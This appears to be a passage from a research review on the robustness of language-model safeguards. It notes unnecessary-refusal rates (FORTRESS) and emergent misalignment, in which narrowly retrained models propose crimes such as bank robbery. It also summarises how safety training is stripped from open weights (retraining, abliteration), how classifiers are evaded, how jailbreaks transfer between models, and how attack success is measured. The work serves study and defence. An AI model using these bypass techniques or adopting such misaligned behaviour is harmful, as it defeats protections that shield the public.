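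None of these checks apply once people can download a model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with at most 8 billion parameters each. They tried 40 settings for each attack on each model, and counted only results where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on the 0-to-1 scale that Murphy and colleagues used.

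The limit on lost capability makes this result more meaningful, because a model that agrees to everything but knows little is not much help. Without the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that appeared most harmful after full retraining had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. In smaller experiments, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3 70B were about as easy to alter as the 8-billion-parameter versions, so size does not seem to protect a model, at least in this range.

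Many attackers do not need to remove the safety training themselves. Narayanan and colleagues point out that people have already published models with it removed, and that someone with a small budget could pay for the retraining. Security researchers now use such models as tools. Both attacker models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* were "abliterated" versions of Qwen, meaning somebody had removed the refusal direction, described earlier, from their weights.

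Abliteration involves no retraining and can be very effective. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 13% to 85% on one benchmark and from 7% to 97% on another. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 altered versions of the model answered it, so any single version may have answered fewer.

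It is unclear how many altered models circulate. Developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and releasing a safer version leaves those copies unchanged. But removing refusals gives a model no new abilities, so the danger depends on what the original model could do.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Retraining can also change a model's behaviour on topics that the new data doesn't cover. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

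Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and found that training on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other everyday subjects had a similar effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for providers because a filter for dangerous content is unlikely to flag a plausible mistake about brakes.

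The effect also appears in newer open-weight models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned replies less than 5% of the time before training on wrong advice and more than 40% afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice. The rates depend heavily on the questions. Many researchers use or adapt questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, that Betley and colleagues chose because they might bring out bad behaviour. OLMo misbehaved most often on questions about safety and harm, which are closest to the training data.

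One explanation is that the training strengthens a type of character already represented in the model. Wang and colleagues looked for features, meaning patterns in the model's activations, that became stronger after training on wrong answers, and found one that corresponded to toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. A search of a million web documents for text that activated these features found many stories about villains and domination.

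Another explanation is that new training partly erases safety training, so the model falls back on patterns from pre-training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) discuss this possibility in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, but their evidence for it is modest. On their larger sets of questions, the harmlessness scores of retrained and pre-trained models had an average correlation of about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. OpenAI's experiments also count against forgetting as the full explanation. Wang and colleagues ran the same training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree.

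The form of the data also seems to matter. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written web documents did not reliably cause the effect, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did. Zhang and colleagues produced broad misalignment by training on chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer site. The most down-voted answers caused more misalignment, but the most up-voted ones also caused some, so wrong content cannot be the only cause.

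Emergent misalignment is fairly easy to reverse. About 200 harmless examples were enough to remove it from the model that Wang and colleagues had trained on insecure code. Small amounts of data can evidently make a model's behavior better or worse, which helps whoever trains it last.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers who publish weights have tried to make harmful retraining harder. TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, simulates such attacks while the developer is still training the model. In simplified form, it minimises

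$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack. The first loss is low if the attacked model still prefers refusals, the second is low if the model still handles harmless text well, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. SEAM, another defence, makes learning harmful replies pull the weights in the opposite direction from learning useful ones, so that harmful retraining should ruin the model's general ability.

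The first loss in TAR covers only the attacks that the developer simulates. In the version that Kuo and colleagues trained, the simulated attacks lasted between 4 and 16 steps. An attacker can run many more steps or use a different attack. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper, O'Brien and others, which found that papers on such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. In tests by outside researchers, the best defences withstood several hundred steps.

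The table combines the two 2026 studies. Harm is a score from 0 to 1 in the first four rows and a percentage of requests answered in the last two.

| Defence | Attack | Harm without defence | Harm with defence | Cost in capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAR, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Worst of nine attacks | 0.88 | 0.76 | MMLU-Pro falls from about 45% to 18% |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine, Llama 3 8B models | Average of harmful attacks | About 0.85 for the Instruct model | At least 0.70 | MMLU-Pro falls from 38–46% to 7–9% |
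| Booster, Qwen3-8B | At most 64 steps, mostly harmless data | 0.56 | 0.07 | 8 points of MMLU-Pro on Llama 3 8B Instruct |
| Booster and a version of TAR, three models | Full-strength retraining | Not compared here | At least 0.82 | As above for Booster |
| SEAM, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Abliteration, no retraining | 85% | 73% | Generally worse at following instructions |
| TAR, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Abliteration, no retraining | 85% | 26% | Generally worse at following instructions |

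TAR is the strongest candidate for a partial success, but Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR model had lost much of its ability before anyone attacked it. About 8 points of the drop came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. CTRL and T-Vaccine left the Llama models scoring about as well as guessing.

Booster's result is encouraging because 64 training steps on mostly harmless data resembles what a careless customer might do. The defence could therefore prevent accidental damage even if it fails against a determined attacker. But it reduced harm only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B, so the benefit varies a lot between models.

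TAR's lead over SEAM under abliteration is also less certain than the table suggests. When Kuo and colleagues picked a single altered version in advance instead of counting the best of 96, the rates were 6% for TAR and 58% for SEAM, which supports the ranking. But on another benchmark, their paper gives TAR's rate as 33% in one place and 77% in another. They also argue that both defences assume the attacker has to teach the model something harmful, when the harmful knowledge is already in the model and the attacker only has to stop it from refusing.

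### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They flagged suspect documents with a list of keywords, and in some versions they then used a small classifier to select which of those to remove. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

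The researchers used a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless biology related to weapons, rather than testing real weapons knowledge. They removed questions that models could guess from the answer options alone, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, with up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted relearning it throughout, holding out more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pre-training. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. They observed no loss of unrelated ability in the filtered models.

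Ten thousand steps is still not a lot for a serious attacker, since the retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end processors and running it longer would cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting the text is harder. The test and datasets they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make, and material about real weapons would probably be harder to assemble. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much text an attacker would need.

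Filtered models also did well on questions about information they had never learned when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage. An attacker who can find the right passage has less need of the model, although the model could still help them understand it.

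The models were small and had no instruction training, and multiple-choice questions test only part of what it takes to build a weapon. The results may not carry over to larger models, which could infer missing facts from related ones.

Filtering training data has worked less well against harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and those models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. Earlier studies found that this kind of filtering sometimes made models easier to jailbreak after safety training, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

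O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how much precise information each requires. A laboratory procedure consists of many specific facts that appear in relatively few documents. If a developer removes those documents, an attacker has to supply the missing facts one by one. Being insulting, or agreeing to a request that one should refuse, takes almost no specialist knowledge, and ordinary writing is full of examples. The features behind emergent misalignment are consistent with this explanation. To keep a model from learning what a villain is like, a developer would have to remove a good deal of fiction and history, and ten examples might still be enough to teach it to comply.

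## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate depends on what researchers count as one attempt, how many times they try each request, and who judges the replies. Because of these choices, two teams could attack the same model equally well but report rates that differ several-fold.

### Attempts and requests

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco used static techniques to try each of 7,826 requests six ways on Opus 4.8. Of the 46,956 attempts, 80 succeeded, or 0.17%. But an attacker who can also try each request six ways wants to know how many requests succeed at least once. That share is 1.0% if the 80 successes came from 80 different requests, and 0.18% if they came from 14, the fewest possible with six attempts per request. The totals alone don't show where in that range the true figure falls.

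What counts as an attempt affects comparisons between attacks. Franco counted each tree search on a request as one attempt, even though the search sends several prompts at each of up to three steps. Its 8.5% success rate (667 of 7,826 attempts) is therefore a rate per request. Comparing it with the static techniques' 0.17% makes tree search look 50 times as successful, but the gap could be as small as a factor of eight if both rates were calculated per request.

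The rate per prompt helps a provider estimate how much harmful output a stream of attacks would produce. The rate per request matters more to an attacker who wants one particular answer, provided the study also gives the number of tries. Timm and colleagues instead count the jailbreaks that work on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Their total would exclude a jailbreak that worked on 70%, even though an attacker could use it successfully on most of those requests.

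An average also depends on the mix of requests. Franco's requests fall into 55 subcategories of 28 to 599 requests each, and about a fifth of the requests concern advice and decision-making. The overall rate weights each subcategory by size, regardless of how dangerous it is. Of the 80 static successes on Opus 4.8, 21 were on cybersecurity requests, so up to about 3% of those requests may have succeeded.

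Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that some requests in popular test sets are poor tests. Of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, 24 are for bomb-making instructions, so one weakness can count 24 times. Another set includes a request to say whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. A third includes a request for ideas for using cannabis edibles, which GPT-4 readily answered without a jailbreak.

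Souly and colleagues compiled 313 requests that major models refused and that have checkable answers. They chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, which makes scoring easier and publication safer. But an attack that scores perfectly may therefore give an attacker little more than an hour of web searching would.

### Judges that misread replies

The simplest judge is a program that searches for refusal phrases and counts every other reply as a success. Souly and colleagues give examples of useless replies that this method counts as successes. Asked how to distribute lewd pictures of classmates, one jailbroken model agreed enthusiastically but gave no help. Another reply only split the question into a list of phrases. Souly and colleagues also tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic,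 and found that the replies were generally vacuous or incoherent.

Their own judge, StrongREJECT, is a language model that decides whether the reply refuses and rates how specific and convincing it is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

The value of "refused" is 0 or 1. The judge also rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and the program rescales these two ratings to run from 0 to 1. A reply that does not refuse and gets 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing therefore scores (0.75 + 0.25)/2, or 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer rated 1 on both.

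To compare judges with people, Souly and colleagues collected replies to 60 requests under 17 jailbreaks. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B resisted most of these, so the researchers added Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, to get enough harmful replies. Five hired labellers scored the replies, and the researchers treated the median score for each of 1,361 replies as correct. All scores run from 0 to 1.

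| Judge | Average bias (positive means too high) | Average size of error | Correlation with people's ranking of the jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| Judge prompt from PAIR | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
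| StrongREJECT | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

Searching replies for refusal phrases tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, probably because attacks that garble a reply also remove the usual refusal wording. A researcher who relied on it to find the best attack could easily have picked one of the worst. HarmBench, which another team released at about the same time, did nearly as well as StrongREJECT.

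StrongREJECT's advantage comes largely from recognising worthless replies. On replies that people scored above zero, its average error was 0.196, close to the 0.212 when GPT-4 rated harmfulness. Its formula also has no term for accuracy, even though a convincing answer can be wrong.

In 2026, Timm and colleagues checked their automated evaluators against 600 human labels from FAR.AI's own red-teamers, who were not specialists in the subjects. When two red-teamers labelled the same reply, they mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The final human labels matched the automated evaluators' verdict on 89.0% of replies.

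The final labels came from two rounds of labelling. The automated evaluators disagreed with the first human labels on 84 replies, and reviewers who saw neither verdict labelled these again. They overturned the human label in 18 cases, so about a fifth of the evaluators' apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. Nobody rechecked the replies on which the evaluators and the human labels agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain, and the 89.0% is probably a little too high.

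The direction of a judge's error can depend on how well the attack works. If $r$ is the true success rate, $m$ the share of successes the judge misses and $f$ the share of failures it counts as successes, then

$$\text{measured rate} = r(1-m) + (1-r)f$$

With the error rates of FAR.AI's evaluators ($m = 23.6\%$, $f = 2.3\%$), an attack that really worked half the time would score about 39%. One that worked 1% of the time would score about 3%, and most of its counted successes would be false. False successes hardly matter at FAR.AI's threshold of 75%, but they could outnumber the real ones in a rate as low as Franco's 0.17%, so there is good reason to have several judges confirm each success. False successes may be rarer when a model mostly refuses outright. FAR.AI's sample included 100 replies from Claude Opus 4.7, all from failed attacks, and the evaluators judged every one correctly.

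Replies that refuse and then provide what was asked for cause the opposite error. In one case Franco describes, the model declined to help with what it called emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". Franco counts this as a jailbreak and warns that a judge who reads only the opening will get such cases wrong. That label seems right when the reply contains a working attack method, but it is less clear for a list of manipulation tactics, which a book for victims might also contain. StrongREJECT's formula scores such a reply zero if the judge marks it as a refusal, whatever follows the opening.

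FAR.AI told its labellers to ignore a reply's opening and judge its content, and to count the reply as a failure if it helped with a different harmful task from the one the attacker wanted.

The number of judges who must confirm a success can affect the attack success rate as much as the judges' mistakes. On Opus 4.8, the combined success rate of tree search and persuasion was 10.4% when any one of Franco's five judges could confirm a success, and 1.4% when all five had to agree.

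### Which safeguard stopped the attack?

A request to a commercial chatbot may have to pass an input filter, the model's trained refusals and an output filter. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{input passes}) \times P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{output passes})$$

where each of the last two probabilities assumes that the attack got through the step before. A success rate of 2% could come from a model that complies with 2% of attacks and has no filters at all. It could also come from a model that complies with every attack it receives, behind an input filter that stops 98% of them. The two products look equally safe from outside, but anyone who found a way round the filter would have complete control of the second one.

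Account controls also affect the measured success rate because they limit how many times an attacker can try. If a provider suspends a tester's account after 50 prompts, the study measures the effect of only 50 prompts, and the same model would give a different result under another provider's rules.

A successful attack on a product shows that both the model's training and any filters failed on that prompt. But the success rate does not show how often training alone would fail, since the filters may have blocked other prompts that the model would have answered. A failed attack is even harder to interpret because any one safeguard could have stopped it. Neither result separates the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of safety training.

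It isn't always clear which safeguards a test included. Franco attacked the Claude models through a hosted interface and notes that finished products have further system prompts, filters and monitoring that would reduce the success rates. But Fable 5's many empty replies suggest a filter may have been active on the hosted interface too.

Several study designs can separate the safeguards.

| Design | What it can isolate | Main difficulty |
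| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack downloaded weights with no filters | Safety training as a whole | Developers of the strongest closed models do not publish the weights |
| Attack saved versions of one model from before and after RLHF | The effect of RLHF | Few developers publish every stage |
| Run the same attacks with filters on and off | The effect of the filters | The developer has to cooperate |
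| Log which safeguard blocked each prompt | Where each attack failed | A prompt blocked early never tests the later safeguards |
| Use a helpful-only model, trained to help without refusing | Other safeguards, or loss of ability | The developer has to supply the model |

Only the second design measures RLHF itself. The 2022 red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues is an early example. It compared RLHF models with versions that had no safety measures. Researchers could repeat this comparison on recent open models whose developers publish a version from each stage of training, but these models are generally weaker than the ones people worry about most.

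*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, separates the safeguards in another way. Researchers applied each of 28 jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology prompts, had a Claude model reply, and recorded how often Anthropic's latest classifier let the exchange through. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that stops a classifier from blocking a request when placed before it, got past the classifier 92–100% of the time on three Claude models.

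This figure measures how well the jailbreaks get past the filter, whatever the model then does. It is not an attack success rate, because a classifier that looks for harmful content should also let a polite refusal through. The researchers separately tested whether a jailbroken model could still give good answers.

### How much ability a jailbreak costs

An attacker may get a detailed reply that is wrong. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) measured how much ability models lose when jailbroken, which they call the jailbreak tax, on models including Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the summary in the Anthropic paper, they tried eight attacks on questions in mathematics and biology. The loss ranged from almost nothing for fine-tuning and many-shot jailbreaking to more than 90% for attacks that have another model rewrite the request, such as PAIR and tree search.

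Rewriting can change a question's meaning, which may explain the worst results. If the same happens with harmful requests, some of PAIR and tree search's successes on newer models may be less useful to an attacker than they seem. Franco's judges looked for harm in the replies, and a harmful reply can contain serious errors.

The Anthropic researchers measured the loss on newer models. Most of their 28 jailbreaks came from bug-bounty participants and professional red-teamers, and 19 of them used ciphers. They tested five Claude models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, mainly in biology, using harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of prompting the model to reason about the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They defined the loss as

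$$\text{relative loss} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy without it}}$$

so a model that falls from 80% to 60% has lost a quarter of its accuracy. The table gives average accuracy without a jailbreak and then with one, for the weakest model and the strongest.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
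| WMDP Bio, knowledge related to weapons | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| VCT, virology | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA, laboratory protocols | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios, planning DNA assembly | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |
| Average relative loss | 33.1% | 7.7% |

Most of the loss for Opus 4.6 came from CloningScenarios. Its average loss on the other four benchmarks was only 3.5%. On every benchmark, including CloningScenarios, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker who jailbreaks a new model may therefore lose about as much ability as they would by using a somewhat older one.

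For Haiku 4.5, the relative loss probably understates the damage because guessing gives some right answers. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so a model that guessed would score about 25%. Haiku lost 39% of its score, but about 64% of its advantage over guessing.

Much of the difference between models comes from their ability to read ciphers. In a sample of transcripts, Opus 4.5 decoded several that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers lowered benchmark performance by less than 10% on average for every model from Sonnet 4 upwards. Longer jailbreaks generally lowered performance more. Performance also fell more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that mostly test recall, although five benchmarks are too few to be sure about this last pattern.

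An attacker can do better than the average jailbreak, because they need only one that both gets past the safeguards and preserves the model's ability. One complicated cipher got past the classifier 52–92% of the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced the ability of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%, perhaps because it leaves the question in plain language. The researchers found no sign that text that fooled the classifier more thoroughly degraded the answers more.

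They conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a strong model much less useful. This seems well supported for short questions, at least for Claude models, but the evidence on longer tasks is less clear. In a preliminary experiment, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 carried out 30 biology research tasks in which it could search the web and delegate work. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40%, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. Because this version was trained to help without refusing, refusals should explain little of the drop.

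Errors that hardly affect a single answer can ruin a long task. If ten steps all have to be right and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, the task succeeds 74% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds only 35% of the time. But the researchers adapted the jailbreaks to longer tasks in only one way, and an attacker might find another that reduces accuracy less. The models also often slipped out of the cipher into plain language, where a monitor could have caught them, so the experiment does not establish how useful a successful hidden attack would be.

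### Novices in a laboratory

An accurate answer helps someone only if they can use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, using harmless materials, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

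The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only 4 of 77 people with access to the models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%). The models may have helped with individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

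After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit.

The trial was planned around expected completion rates of about 19% for people without models and 40% for people with them. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from the models, but weak evidence that there was no benefit.

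The participants did not have to jailbreak the models. Hong and colleagues state that the models' safety classifiers were off, and their description of the models does not mention any change to trained refusals. Switching off a classifier leaves those refusals in place, so the models may still have refused some requests. Refusals may have been rare, since the tasks used ordinary laboratory techniques and harmless materials. The trial mainly tests how useful a model's help is when the model provides it, and gives little evidence about how well either safeguard works.

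The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. A judge that scores replies on how specific and convincing they are could easily have rated these answers highly, and a novice would have trouble noticing the mistakes. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

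A malicious novice would face further obstacles. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials. Hong and colleagues also set the tasks separately, so nobody had to carry out the whole process. Someone with more training, however, might get much more out of the same answers because they could spot errors and ask better questions.

The trial's models are also more than a year old. Sonnet 4, which participants could use, gets 63.6% on CloningScenarios without a jailbreak, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort gets 73.2% even with a jailbreak. Newer models might therefore make fewer of the mistakes that held people back in the assembly task. It is hard to predict how much further a novice would get with them, because the mid-2025 models had also done well on biology benchmarks before the trial.

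## How far the results carry over to other models, harms and settings

### Across developers and versions

The result that holds most widely is that a skilled attacker can find a universal jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its staff pose as attackers and try to get answers that the developer's policy forbids. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that they found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested. The jailbroken systems answered almost as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

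The effort required varied enormously. The institute measures it by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak.

| Comparison | Quicker to jailbreak | Slower to jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (older) | Over 7 hours (newer) |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
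| Open and closed weights | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed, well defended) |

The roughly fortyfold increase in the first row would hardly show up in an attack success rate. The AI Security Institute reports that its jailbreaks worked on 98% of requests to the older model and 89% of requests to the newer one. A publicly known attack was enough for the older model, but the newer one took a novel and complex attack.

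In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the same tests, Xander Davies (2025) calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". The institute's red team, which he leads, had been attacking these companies' models for two years, so another team might take much longer. Each row also compares a single pair of unnamed systems or requests, so the fortyfold increase is not an industry average.

By May 2026, the institute was still finding major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, according to a New York Times article republished in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

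The institute found little sign that more capable models are harder to jailbreak. It compared models' scores on GPQA's science questions with how often they resisted attacks from a public competition. The science scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). The competition tested AI agents, and the relationship could be different for ordinary chat.

The institute attributes the progress mainly to how much developers invested in safeguards, including classifiers, further safety training and quick fixes for reported jailbreaks. This fits FAR.AI's results, in which two products had hundreds of universal jailbreaks and two had none. The extra hours are therefore evidence about whole products, and nobody can say how many of those hours came from better safety training.

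The spread between models is similarly wide on fixed sets of prompts. For *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), experienced red-teamers wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. Each came with four to seven yes-or-no questions about the harmful details a reply might contain, and a harmless counterpart to test for unnecessary refusals. The table shows scores for harmful detail and unnecessary refusals, both from 0 to 100, for four of the 26 models tested.

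| Model | Risk score | Refusals of harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.06 |

Some of the spread in risk scores reflects how readily each model refuses prompts in general, but o1 had a fairly low risk score with only a quarter as many unnecessary refusals as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Red-teamers wrote the prompts while probing several developers' models, so that the set would not single out one company. These models are now old, and the scores are mainly useful for showing that a result from one developer is weak evidence about another's products.

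A result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer harmless prompts than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had a much higher risk score, and Franco's 2026 tests suggest a smaller decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Changing a model's settings can also affect the result. Help Net Security reports that switching on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of Cisco's long-conversation attacks roughly in half, by more than 40 percentage points.

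### When a jailbreak works on another model

Jailbreak suffixes optimised on the open-weight model Vicuna also worked on several closed models in 2023, but mostly stopped working on later versions. To find out what determines whether a jailbreak transfers, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies per prompt from each model. They measured a prompt's strength by the average StrongREJECT score of its replies, and counted the prompt as a success if at least one reply scored 0.5 or higher.

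To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that a model represents most similarly in its activations. Similarity is the overlap between the two models' lists:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbour pairs that both models list}}{\text{neighbour pairs that either model lists}}$$

If half of the entries in each model's lists also appear in the other's, the similarity is 50/150, or one third. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure should not depend on how either model refuses.

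Jailbreaks that were stronger on one model were more likely to work on another, and their strength on the first model better predicted their success on the second when the two models were more similar. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, while jailbreaks transferred well between some dissimilar models and badly between others. This relationship was more consistent among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

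An attacker can also make a substitute model more similar to the target. In three experiments, Angell and colleagues trained one open-weight model to imitate another's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in some of the imitator's own refusals so that it would still refuse harmful requests. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then transferred better to the target, although the imitator's training data included none of the target's replies to harmful requests. A provider that screens only for harmful requests would not notice someone collecting this data. But the targets had at most 27 billion parameters and no separate filters, and the experiments did not include a current commercial product.

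Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. Their results do not clearly distinguish between these explanations, because two models that represent text similarly may also have similar gaps in their safety training.

Some kinds of attack hardly transfer between models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested pictures optimised to jailbreak models that read both images and text. The optimised picture always worked on the model or models it was made for but never on another model, even when the researchers optimised one picture against eight models at once. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) reported much the same result for a different type of model. An optimised picture raised the success rate on another model by 1.2 percentage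 points, compared with 32.5 points for text suffixes.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Models trained on similar data learn to respond to text in similar ways, but their internal numbers can be quite different. A text attack can therefore carry over to another model, while an attack that directly adjusts one model's internal numbers has little effect on another. They argue that in many systems that accept pictures, picture attacks behave more like the second kind, because a separate component turns the picture into internal numbers that the language model never received from text.

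They illustrate this with two simplified networks. The first turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ internal numbers, $\phi(x)$, and produces the output $w\cdot\phi(x)$. The second rotates the whole list but adjusts its final step to compensate, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any change to $x$ then has an identical effect on both. If an attacker instead adds the most damaging possible change directly to the first network's internal numbers, the same change has a much smaller effect on the second. For a random rotation, the average size of that effect, as a share of the original damage, is approximately

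$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 internal numbers, this is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to work against the attacker as for them.

The experiments matter more than the proof, because real networks are not random rotations of one another. Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed to a model in place of its usual representations of words. These jailbroke the model they were made for but mostly failed on others. Text suffixes optimised on two image-reading models had success rates from 0 to 100% on 14 others, and tended to do better when the models shared a language model. The theory explains why some attacks fail to transfer but does not predict which text attacks will succeed.

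### Across harms

Better protection against one kind of harm often does not extend to others. The AI Security Institute took 5 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, but 10 minutes to find one for other requests. FAR.AI also found that Gemini and Grok were better protected in biology than in other domains, apparently because of filters. Protection can be uneven even within one kind of misuse, and the institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

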